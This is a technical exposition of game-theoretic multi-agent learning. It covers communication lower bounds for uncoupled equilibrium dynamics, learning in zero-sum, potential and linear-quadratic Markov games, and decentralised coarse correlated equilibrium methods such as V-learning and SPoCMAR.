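Suppose Alice has only agent 1's payoff table and Bob has only agent 2's, and they exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. The communication complexity of the problem is the number of bits the best protocol needs in the worst case.

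Alice and Bob can turn any uncoupled learning rule into a protocol. Each of them simulates one agent and announces the action it takes in every round. If there are $|A|$ joint actions, a round reveals at most $\log_2 |A|$ bits. The agents can also do the reverse and carry out any protocol by using their actions as a code, which transmits at least one bit per round. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, combine the two arguments. If the communication complexity is $C$, the best uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds $T$ with

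$$\frac{C}{\log_2 |A|} \le T \le C.$$

When two agents have 1,000 actions each, a round carries about 20 bits, so the number of rounds and the number of bits differ by a factor of at most 20. The lower bound holds however much the agents remember or compute. It also applies to independent learners, because they see less than uncoupled agents.

Hart and Mansour used this connection to show that finding an equilibrium in which no agent randomises can take exponentially many rounds. They split $n$ agents, each with two actions, into two halves and give each half a secret set of joint actions. Agents earn 2 if the joint action is in their half's set. If it isn't, two agents in that half play matching pennies, in which one earns 1 if their actions match and the other earns 1 if they differ. A joint action in both sets is an equilibrium because everyone earns the maximum. At any other joint action,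 some agent is losing at matching pennies and can gain by switching actions.

The agents therefore have to find out whether the two sets overlap, a classic problem in communication complexity that takes $2^n$ bits. For 30 agents, that is about a billion bits, or about 36 million rounds at 30 bits per round. Agents with equally large payoff tables can find a correlated equilibrium with communication that is only polynomial in $n$, so the exponential size of the tables doesn't explain the difficulty.

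These bounds concern exact equilibria, and an approximate one might have been much easier to find. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that it isn't, even if the agents may randomise. For some fixed error $\epsilon > 0$, any uncoupled rule needs

- at least about $N^{\epsilon}$ rounds in some two-player games with $N$ actions each;
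- at least about $2^{\epsilon n}$ rounds in some games with $n$ agents and two actions each, even if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the agents may play arbitrarily.

The proof splits the end-of-line problem between the two parties. To learn where an arrow leads, they have to combine an entry from a table that only Alice has with an index that only Bob has. As in the PPAD-hardness proofs, a continuous function $f$ represents the lines, and its approximate fixed points lie only at the ends of the lines.

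A simple game would then make the agents find a fixed point. Agent 1 picks a point $x$ and loses the squared distance from $x$ to agent 2's point $y$, while agent 2 loses the squared distance from $y$ to $f(x)$. At equilibrium, $x$, $y$ and $f(x)$ are nearly equal. But agent 2's payoffs can depend only on Bob's secrets, and $f$ also depends on Alice's. So the actual game also rewards agent 2 for correctly announcing which part of the graph $x$ corresponds to and the matching indices, and agent 1 for correctly announcing the table entries at those indices. Agent 2's loss then depends on the value of $f$ implied by these announcements, which are almost always correct at equilibrium.

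The two-player bound is weak if the exponent is tiny. With an exponent of 0.01, a million actions would give a bound of about one round. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the bound to $N^{2-o(1)}$ bits, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. This is close to the $N^2$ numbers that Alice would need to send Bob her whole table. An approximate equilibrium has a short description, of about $(\log N)^2$ bits, so almost all of the communication goes into finding it.

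The difficulty also depends on which equilibrium the agents seek and how much error they accept. Two agents can find an approximate CCE by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in $\log N$. The same is true of an approximate Nash equilibrium if they accept an error of 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### An obstacle that remains when agents know all the payoffs

Even a rule that uses every agent's payoffs can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) study continuous rules that determine the next strategies from the current ones. For one variant of rock-paper-scissors, they prove that no such rule can both leave every equilibrium unchanged and reliably lead the players to an equilibrium from every starting point.

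The equilibria of this game form a six-sided closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. A rule with both properties would continuously shrink the whole space onto the loop while leaving the loop in place. That is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, just as a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. The rule $\dot x = x^* - x$ is not a counterexample, because it moves the players away from every equilibrium except the chosen one, $x^*$.

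The loop depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe rules that converge to the exact equilibria. Their algorithm for constructing these rules takes exponential time unless PPAD problems are easy, so computation is again the obstacle. They also prove that, for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09, there is a set of games with positive volume in which no continuous rule settles on exactly the set of $\epsilon$-approximate equilibria. This result doesn't depend on coincidences, but a learner could still reach some of those equilibria and not others.

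### Searching at random

Randomised rules avoid both the smoothness argument and the topological one. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a simple example in which agents need to remember only the last two rounds. An agent repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in both rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the agents eventually play it twice in a row and then keep playing it for ever. With ten agents, two actions each and a single such equilibrium, they have to play that one joint action out of 1,024 twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

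Agents in this scheme must see each other's actions. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, removed this requirement with a rule for agents that may not even know they have an opponent:

1. The agent draws its actions from one mixed strategy for a "day" of many rounds.
2. At rare, random moments it instead tries an action chosen uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day, it compares the average payoff of each action during these experiments with its average payoff in the other rounds.
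4. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the agent draws a new mixed strategy at random from a finite grid. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

In any finite two-player game, with suitable settings of the rule, the agents' strategies are an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at every sufficiently late time. Away from equilibrium, an agent soon notices a better action and draws a new strategy. Near equilibrium, neither agent sees a reason to change. The agents never know that they have reached an equilibrium, and an unlucky run of experiments will eventually make one of them change strategy. The proof shows that they find an approximate equilibrium much faster than they lose it. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the strategies converge with probability 1.

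The grid can be very large. With five actions and probabilities in multiples of 1/20, each agent has 10,626 mixed strategies, so the two agents have about 113 million combinations. Each trial also takes a whole day of rounds.

*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) replaces the statistics with four "moods". A content agent repeats its action, occasionally experiments, and keeps a new action only if it gives a higher payoff. If its payoff changes while it isn't experimenting, another agent must have changed its action. For one round it becomes hopeful if the payoff rose or watchful if it fell. If a drop persists, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it settles on one. In almost every game that has an equilibrium without randomisation, the agents play such an equilibrium at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time, provided they experiment rarely enough.

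A single successful experiment is enough to change a joint action that isn't an equilibrium, but leaving an equilibrium for good takes at least two experiments close together. If each agent experiments once in 100 rounds, single successful experiments happen on the scale of 100 rounds, and two close together happen on the scale of 10,000. The agents may experiment at different rates, as long as the rates shrink towards zero in proportion to each other.

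All these rules search through combinations of actions or strategies, so the time they need grows exponentially with the number of agents. The communication bounds show that a better rule can't avoid this in general. Göös and Rubinstein don't consider exhaustive search a plausible explanation of how agents reach an equilibrium, and they ask for uncoupled rules that are much faster. Their lower bound shows that no such rules exist for two-player games when the allowed error is small.

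### Learning rules with a memory

Agents can also use memory without searching at random. In the circle game, suppose each agent reacts to a forecast of its successor's excess $d_{i+1}$ one time unit ahead, extrapolated from the current speed:

$$\dot d_i = -\left(d_{i+1} + \dot d_{i+1}\right).$$

The eigenvalues change to −0.5 and about −0.5 ± 0.87i. Deviations now halve every 1.4 units of time, whereas without the forecast they doubled. An agent can estimate the speed by comparing its current payoffs with a running average of earlier ones. Because the rule tracks this average as well as the strategy, Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover it, even though the rule is still uncoupled.

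Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for every finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every agent plays every action with positive probability, some higher-order uncoupled learning rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. A version of this result holds for agents that see only the payoffs they receive.

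But the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games for which no single higher-order rule can learn the equilibrium of both. An agent that doesn't know the others' payoffs can't tell which of the two games it is in, so it can't know which rule to use. Some equilibria can also be learned only by a rule whose internal variables are unstable by themselves. An agent with such a rule may fail to find its best action even if the other agents stop changing their strategies, which makes the rule a strange choice for an agent that cares about its own reward.

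So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, instead study which equilibria ordinary self-interested rules can learn. Under these rules, each agent gradually moves towards a smoothed best response, which gives every action some probability and better actions more. The rules converge at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ to equilibria with local uniform stability. At such an equilibrium, no small joint change of strategies would make everyone better off, if we ignore the parts of each agent's payoff that its own action doesn't affect. Agents may therefore fail to learn a mixed equilibrium because they could all do better with other strategies.

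### Two-player zero-sum Markov games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. It could therefore compute its equilibrium strategy without communicating, so neither the uncoupledness theorem nor the communication bounds apply. Independent learners still have to discover the payoffs by playing, but they don't need any information that only the opponent has.

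Zero-sum games also remove the need for a shared signal after learning. Suppose two agents have played a one-shot game for $T$ rounds, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies. If $u$ is agent 1's payoff, then

$$\max_x u(x, \bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{1,T} + \mathrm{Reg}_{2,T}}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the total the two agents could gain by deviating from the averages, because the payoffs they received cancel when the regrets are added. If both regrets are small, the averages are an approximate Nash equilibrium, and each agent can compute its own average privately.

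The strategies the agents play during learning may not converge. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the agents' deviations from playing heads half the time, and let agent 1's payoff be proportional to $xy$. If both agents take small gradient steps to increase their own payoffs, then $x$ changes by $\eta y$ and $y$ by $-\eta x$. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

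One remedy is to let one agent learn much more slowly than the other. The fast agent then stays close to a best response, so the slow agent in effect improves its payoff against the worst possible opponent, which is the goal of a minimax strategy. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that this works in a polynomial number of episodes when both agents run policy gradient independently in a zero-sum Markov game. The guarantee covers the slow agent's policies on average over the run. The agents must agree beforehand which of them will be slow, which is a form of coordination even though they exchange nothing while learning.

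In another approach, each agent quickly updates its policy in each state and slowly updates its estimate of the state's value. While these estimates barely change, the agents face an almost fixed zero-sum stage game in every state, and learning rules based on best responses converge in such games. The slow updates then carry out minimax value iteration, which always converges in two-player zero-sum games. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) reports that Leslie and co-authors used this separation in 2020 to prove convergence in continuous time.

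Later versions learn only from the rewards the agent receives, so they are payoff-based in the sense of the second section. Chen and co-authors showed that one of them needs at most about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, apart from an error from smoothing the best responses. In these methods neither agent has to learn more slowly than the other, but both must follow the same scheme of fast and slow updates.

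### What it costs to play well in every round

A designer may want the current policies to approach equilibrium, not only their average over training. Theorists call this stronger property last-iterate convergence. Averages are awkward to use when the policies are neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't generally average their behaviour. A robot whose policy keeps circling the equilibrium may also never settle into good behaviour.

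Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that independent learners' current strategies cannot approach equilibrium as fast as their average strategies can. Their result concerns zero-sum one-shot games in which the agents see only their own noisy rewards. It also limits what is possible in zero-sum Markov games, which include one-shot games. After $T$ rounds, the average strategies can have an error of about $T^{-1/2}$, but the best possible rate for the current strategies is about $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategies and 100 million for the current ones.

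The proof uses a game with two rows and two columns. The numbers are the probabilities that the row agent loses, and $e$ is a small number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $2/3 - e$ | $1/3 + e$ |
| **Bottom** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column agent's equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time, whatever $e$ is. The row agent's depends on $e$. It must play Top with probability 0.59 if $e$ is 0.05 and 0.43 if $e$ is −0.05. But when the column agent plays its equilibrium strategy, both rows lose exactly half the time regardless of $e$, so the row agent learns nothing about $e$. It can learn the sign of $e$ only when the column agent deviates, and a deviation of size $\delta$ gives information proportional to $(\delta e)^2$ per round.

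Over $T$ rounds, the row agent therefore needs $T\delta^2 e^2$ to be at least about 1. If the column agent may deviate by a constant amount, the row agent can detect an $e$ as small as $T^{-1/2}$. If the current strategies have to approach equilibrium, $\delta$ must shrink along with the permitted error $f$. Setting both $\delta$ and $e$ to about $f$ gives $Tf^4 \approx 1$, so $f$ is about $T^{-1/4}$.

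Fiegel and colleagues also give two algorithms that reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. In the first, both agents explore in the same rounds, which they choose using one shared random number drawn at the start, and otherwise play their best current estimates. The second needs no averages, but the agents must know $T$ in advance to set its parameters, unless they restart it with longer and longer horizons. If the agents could see each other's actions, they could estimate the whole payoff table and reach $T^{-1/2}$ in the current strategies as well.

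### Markov potential games

A Markov game is a potential game if a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives:

$$V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} = \Phi(\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

With a common reward, $\Phi$ is the common value. The agents' rewards may also differ, as long as any agent that raises its own value by changing only its own policy raises $\Phi$ by the same amount. Commuters choosing between congested roads are the standard one-shot example.

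Because $V_i$ and $\Phi$ change equally when agent $i$ changes its policy, they have the same gradient with respect to agent $i$'s parameters. Each agent can estimate this gradient from its own rewards, and simultaneous steps climb $\Phi$ just as they climb the team's value in a cooperative game. Let $\eta_i$ be agent $i$'s step size, and suppose it is at most $1/L$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change. A standard calculation then gives

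$$\Phi(\text{after}) \ge \Phi(\text{before}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla_i \Phi \rVert^2.$$

Since $\Phi$ has a maximum, it can't keep rising by a fixed amount, so at least one of the first $T$ steps has a gradient of size about $1/\sqrt{T}$ or less. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, a policy with a nearly zero gradient is nearly a best response to the others' current policies, so the agents are close to a Nash equilibrium at that step. They therefore reach an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium within about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps.

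This count assumes exact gradients. Leonardos and co-authors proved a bound of this kind in 2021, and their bound for agents that estimate the gradients from play is about $1/\epsilon^6$ episodes. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is a million episodes instead of 100 steps, ignoring constant factors.

The agents can use different step sizes, because each agent's step contributes its own positive term to the inequality. But every step size must be below $1/L$, and $L$ depends on the whole game and usually grows with the number of agents. An agent that doesn't know how many others are learning therefore can't be sure that its steps are small enough.

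A Markov game can be a potential game in every state taken separately and still not be a Markov potential game, because actions also influence which state comes next. The exact potential and the permitted error also matter. Hart and Mansour studied a larger class of one-shot games, in which every sequence of self-improving moves ends, and found that $n$ agents can still need to exchange about $2^{n/2}$ bits to find an exact equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

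Independent gradient learners may also end up at a poor equilibrium, like the one worth 7 in the climbing game. Kiremitci and colleagues show that agents can select a good one if each can broadcast one bit per round. The agents explore joint policies at random, and each sends "discontent" if it could gain more than its tolerance by deviating. Otherwise it sends "content" with a probability that grows with its own value. All agents send "content" together most often at the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, so they can identify it by counting how often this happens.

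The method works in any finite Markov game that has a suitable deterministic equilibrium. But it explores all joint deterministic policies, and two agents with three actions each in a five-state game have $243^2 = 59{,}049$ of them.

### Linear-quadratic games

The third class has continuous states and actions. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and everybody's actions, plus noise, and each agent's cost is quadratic. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, illustrate this with firms that sell the same product. The price $p_t$ adjusts slowly to the firms' total output:

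$$p_{t+1} = s\,p_t + (1-s)\Big(a - b\sum_m q_t^m\Big) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $q_t^m$ is firm $m$'s output, and $s$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how sticky the price is. Each firm knows its own costs but not $s$, $a$ or $b$, and may not know that it has competitors. It fits a linear model that predicts the next price from the current price and its own output, then computes the best policy for that model and adds some random exploration. It later repeats the process with more data.

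The fitted model is wrong, but usefully so. Suppose there is one rival, whose output is $f + Gp_t$. Substituting this into the price equation gives

$$p_{t+1} = \big[s - (1-s)\,b\,G\big]\,p_t + (1-s)(a - b f) - (1-s)\,b\,q_t + \text{noise}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $G = 0.4$, the firm estimates the coefficient of the current price as 0.3. The price's true stickiness is 0.5, and the difference is the effect of the rival's reactions. The firm's plan is therefore a good response to the rival, even though the firm doesn't know the rival exists. This works because the rival's policy is linear in the price, so a linear model's coefficients can capture its influence. In a general Markov game, an agent's averaged transition probabilities also include the effects of the others' policies, as the second section showed, but the agents' repeated best responses need not converge.

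In a linear-quadratic game they do, if the equilibrium is stable enough that repeated best responses shrink the distance to it by some factor $\zeta < 1$ each time. Chu and colleagues prove that the policies then converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The agents update after longer and longer periods, each $\lambda$ times the length of the last. If $\zeta$ is small, estimation limits the speed, and the error falls like $t^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Otherwise the best responses are the bottleneck. After $k$ updates about $\lambda^k$ time steps have passed and the error has shrunk by $\zeta^k$, which gives a rate of

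$$t^{\ln \zeta / \ln \lambda}.$$

If the periods double in length, the switch between the two cases comes at $\zeta \approx 0.84$. With $\zeta = 0.9$, halving the error takes almost 100 times as much data.

The agents may update at different, even random, times and explore at different rates, as long as each agent's exploration fades so that it stops distorting the others' estimates. But no agent can check the stability condition from its own data, because the condition depends on every agent's rewards. In simulations by Chu and colleagues of a game whose equilibrium was not globally stable, the policies kept oscillating.

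## How can independent learners find a coarse correlated equilibrium?

Outside special classes like these, independent learners can't always reach a Nash equilibrium quickly, but they can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In a one-shot game, they reach a CCE if every agent has low regret. An agent could treat a Markov game as a one-shot game whose actions are complete policies, but even with 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps it would have $2^{50}$ deterministic Markov policies, about a quadrillion. V-learning (Jin et al., 2021) instead gives each agent a separate learning problem for every state and time step, with only as many options as the agent has actions.

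### What each agent does

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1. For each step $h$ and state $s$, an agent keeps a value estimate $V_h(s)$, a count $N_h(s)$ of its visits, and probabilities $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$ for its own actions. The value starts at $H+1-h$, the most the agent could still earn from that step on. The count starts at 0 and the probabilities start out equal. When the agent reaches state $s$ at step $h$, it does the following:

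1. It draws an action $a$ from $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$, receives reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$.
2. It adds 1 to $N_h(s)$ and calls the new count $t$.
3. It moves its running estimate towards what it just experienced, plus a bonus $\beta_t$:

$$\tilde V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s) + \alpha_t\,\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\,\big].$$

4. It sets $V_h(s)$ to the smaller of $\tilde V_h(s)$ and $H+1-h$.
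5. It gives the action $a$ and the loss $\big(H - r - V_{h+1}(s')\big)/H$ to a bandit algorithm that serves only this state and step, and gets back new probabilities $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s)$.

The update resembles Q-learning, but each agent stores one value for each state and step, with no separate values for different actions. With ten agents, ten actions each, 100 states and 10 steps, an agent stores 1,000 values and 10,000 action probabilities. A table of joint actions would have ten trillion entries.

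In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss of that action. V-learning uses the adversarial version, in which losses can change arbitrarily from round to round, because the loss of an action depends on the other agents' policies and on the agent's own estimate $V_{h+1}$, which keep changing. Algorithms such as Exp3 divide the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and record 0 for the other actions. If an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.5, the agent records 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the lowest recorded totals, as Hedge does.

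Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3 A_i/t}$, where $A_i$ is the agent's own number of actions and $t$ is the number of visits to the state. With high probability, the bonus keeps the value estimate at or above what the agent could earn by deviating from the final policy. It also makes rarely visited states look valuable, so the agents explore them.

### Why recent visits count for more

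The step size is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

With a step size of $1/t$, the estimate would be a plain average of everything the agent has seen in that state, including early visits when the values of $V_{h+1}$ were still far too high. The larger step size gives those visits much less weight. With $H = 10$, the hundredth visit moves the estimate by a tenth of the error instead of a hundredth, and the first 50 of the 100 visits together have less than 0.1% of the weight.

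In general, the $i$-th of $t$ visits has the weight

$$\alpha_t^i = \alpha_i\,(1-\alpha_{i+1})(1-\alpha_{i+2})\cdots(1-\alpha_t).$$

The weights that one visit receives in all later estimates add up to $1 + 1/H$. An error in the value of one step therefore grows by at most that factor when it passes to the previous step, and by a factor of less than $e \approx 2.72$ over the whole episode. With a step size of $1/t$, the total would grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes, and this growth would compound at every step. However, giving old visits less weight means that each estimate depends on fewer visits, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H$.

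### How many episodes it takes

A rough calculation gives the bound. Let $A$ be the largest number of actions that any single agent has. If $K$ episodes spread evenly over $S$ states at some step, each state gets $K/S$ visits, and its bonuses $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$ add up to about $2\sqrt{H^3AK/S}$. Over all states and steps, the total is about $2\sqrt{H^5SAK}$. Dividing by $K$ gives the average gap between an agent's optimistic estimates and what it earns under the final policy. Since the estimates are at least as high as what the agent could earn by deviating, the possible gain from deviating is at most about

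$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5 S A}{K}}.$$

To find an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, the agents therefore need about $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm. In the example with ten agents and $\epsilon = 1$, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward, the formulas give $10^8$ episodes for V-learning and $10^{18}$ for the centralised method from the first section. With two agents, they give $10^8$ and $10^{10}$.

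V-learning avoids the curse of multiagents because each agent learns only how its own actions have fared against whatever the others were doing, not what each joint action does. V-learning also needs no equilibrium solver, since each update takes a few arithmetic operations and one call to the bandit algorithm.

Every method needs at least about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning's bound is a factor of $H^2$ above the minimum. One factor of $H$ comes from the step size, and Jin and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis of the bandit algorithm could remove the other. With a bandit algorithm that has low regret against rewriting rules, V-learning finds a correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

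### Drawing the equilibrium from the history

Once learning ends, the agents still have to construct the equilibrium. The theorem gives no guarantee for the policies they were using in the last episode, or for a replay of a randomly chosen episode. The CCE is a more complicated mixture of old policies. Each time the agents want to play it, they do the following:

1. They draw an episode number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$.
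2. At step $h$ in state $s$, they look up $t$, the number of times they had visited $s$ at step $h$ before episode $k$.
3. They draw one of those $t$ visits, the $i$-th with probability $\alpha_t^i$, and replace $k$ with the number of the episode in which it took place.
4. Each agent draws an action from the probabilities it had for that state and step in episode $k$. They then move to the next step with the new $k$.

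For example, suppose the agents have trained for three episodes in a game with one state and two steps ($H = 2$). They visited the state at both steps of every episode, so before episode $k$ they had $k-1$ visits at each step. The step sizes are $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 3/4$. A single earlier visit therefore has weight 1. If there were two, the first has weight 1/4 and the second 3/4.

If the agents draw $k = 1$, there is no earlier visit to choose from. Any policy will do, because the value estimate for such a state is still at its maximum and so holds whatever they play. A 2026 variant of V-learning, described below, has the agents choose uniformly at random for the rest of the episode. With that rule, the possibilities are:

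| Episode drawn first | Probability | Policies at step 1 | Policies at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | Uniform (no history) | Uniform (no history) |
| 2 | 1/3 | Those of episode 1 | Uniform (no history before episode 1) |
| 3, then episode 2 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | Those of episode 2 | Those of episode 1 |
| 3, then episode 1 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | Those of episode 1 | Uniform (no history before episode 1) |

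Every draw selects an earlier episode, so the agents never use the policies of episode 3. The policies of episode 1 are also uniform, because the agents had learned nothing yet. With only three episodes, anything the agents have learned therefore appears only in the third row, at step 1, a quarter of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the chance of finding no history at step 1 is 0.1%.

The agents jump between episodes because of how they built their value estimates. When they visited the state at step 1 in episode 2, they judged the outcome by $V_2$, which was then based only on episode 1. So after replaying step 1 of episode 2, they have to play step 2 as they did in episode 1 to earn that value, apart from the bonus.

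An agent that deviates doesn't know the draws, but it might work out something about $k$ from the states it passes through. Telling it the draw at each step could only help it, and even then it could gain very little on average, because its bandit algorithm had low regret over those visits, weighted by $\alpha_t^i$. The guarantee therefore also covers deviations that depend on the history.

### Why the agents need the same draws

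All agents must use the same $k$ at every step. They all see the state, so their visit counts agree, and a common random seed at the start of each episode is enough to make their draws agree too. Jin and colleagues describe this as one round of communication before play. If the three-episode agents drew separately, two of them would end up in the same row of the table with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{144} = \tfrac{7}{24} \approx 0.29.$$

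The rest of the time, the agents would combine policies from different rows. The guarantee doesn't cover these combinations, because each agent learned to do well against what the others were doing in the same episode.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, as they were for average strategies in one-shot games. The two agents can make their draws independently, and their policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium after about $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In a variant of V-learning whose values never rise, the agents can play ordinary Markov policies, but they must first tell each other the episode in which their value for each state and step last fell.

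An agent needs to store up to $HSA_iK$ numbers for its history, which is $10^{12}$ in the example with $10^8$ episodes. Storing only the changes would still take $10^{10}$ numbers, since the agent changes its probabilities in one state per step. A full table of joint action probabilities would need $10^{13}$ numbers, and each extra agent with ten actions would multiply that by ten.

### SPoCMAR and policies without a history

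V-learning's final policy isn't Markov, because the states the agents have already passed through in an episode affect $k$. The policies at all steps change at once during learning, so the agents have to remember which continuation each visit belonged to. SPoCMAR, which Daskalakis and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces a Markov CCE that may change with the time step. The agents learn the steps from last to first, and their estimate of $V_{h+1}$ stays fixed while they learn step $h$. In each state they then face a single fixed stage game, so their average play there is an approximate CCE of that game. They record this average as a list of the joint actions they took in the state. The final policy draws a joint action uniformly at random from this list, with a fresh draw at each step.

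Learning backwards creates a problem with exploration. To learn step $h$, the agents have to reach the relevant states before they have good policies for the earlier steps. SPoCMAR handles this with a growing collection of policies, called a policy cover, and works in rounds:

1. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, the agents follow each policy in the collection, and also uniformly random play, for the first $h-1$ steps. At step $h$ they use their bandit algorithms.
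2. They assign the highest possible value, $H+1-h$, to any state that they can't yet reach often enough at step $h$.
3. When they have a policy for every step, they play it repeatedly and count how often it reaches each state.
4. If it reaches some state often enough for the first time at some step, they add the policy to the collection and start another round. Otherwise they stop and output it.

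There are $HS$ combinations of step and state, and every round except the last adds at least one, so there are at most $HS + 1$ rounds. When the agents stop, their policy hardly ever reaches a state with an artificially high value, so those values have little effect on the result.

The policies in the collection are correlated, so to follow one, all agents must pick the same entry from the list of past joint actions. Each agent stores only its own past actions and uses a shared random number to choose the entry. The agents therefore need common random bits both during learning and afterwards, and an episode that trains step $h$ uses $h-1$ shared random numbers. They don't otherwise communicate, and each sees only the states and its own actions and rewards.

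The method also needs far more episodes, about $H^{10}S^3A/\epsilon^3$. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) reduced this to $H^6S^2A/\epsilon^2$. Both were mainly about games too large for tables, which a later section covers. The second also gave the first efficient method for learning a Markov correlated equilibrium, with a bound that has $A^2$ in place of $A$. The improved bound for a Markov CCE was still the best known according to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024).

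The last column of the table uses the earlier example, with $H = 10$, $S = 100$, ten agents with ten actions each and $\epsilon = 1$. All figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Resulting CCE | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised method | Markov | $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{18}$ |
| V-learning | Depends on the history | $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov | $H^{10}S^3A/\epsilon^3$ | $10^{17}$ |
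| Methods from 2023 | Markov | $H^6S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ |

SPoCMAR's bound is only ten times smaller than the centralised method's in this example, and with nine agents the two would be equal. Its advantage is that the bound doesn't grow as more agents are added, apart from the overhead of exchanging nothing but random bits. The better Markov methods need $HS = 1{,}000$ times as many episodes as V-learning, but they produce a policy that fits in a table of states and steps. Even $10^8$ episodes are feasible only in a simulator, since a warehouse running one episode a minute would need 190 years.

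### Games where only the total matters

In many games with many players, an agent is affected by the total of the others' actions, not by who did what. A fishing crew's catch depends on the total amount of fishing, and an electricity customer's bill depends on total demand. In an aggregative Markov game, an agent's immediate reward depends on the state, its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as their sum. Two papers from 2026 adapt V-learning to such games.

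*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) divides the visits to each state into stages. The agents change their policies at every visit but update the value only at the end of a stage, which gives the bandit algorithm a steadier target. The more the aggregate fluctuates during a stage, the longer the next stage is. The final policy again follows a chain of draws from the history, but the agents draw uniformly from the visits in the previous stage. The bound is about $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, the same as for V-learning in general games, so using the aggregate doesn't improve the guarantee.

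The rule for stage lengths is also flawed because it can keep the stages from growing. Each new length is $\lambda(1+1/H)$ times the current one, rounded down, where $\lambda$ is at most 1 and measures the fluctuation. With $H = 10$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a first stage of ten visits, the formula gives $10.45$, which is rounded down to 10. If $\lambda$ stays at $0.95$, the stages never grow, and the bonus remains larger than the highest possible total reward. The agents then never lower their value estimates, so the bound can't hold for every permitted setting of the rule.

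*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) fixes this by making every stage at least one visit longer than the last. Its agents also learn from the aggregate. Each agent knows its own reward function, so it can use the aggregate to work out the immediate reward each of its actions would have earned. It doesn't know which state the other actions would have led to, so it still has to estimate their long-term effects from the actions it takes. The agent also predicts the next immediate rewards from the average of the earlier ones.

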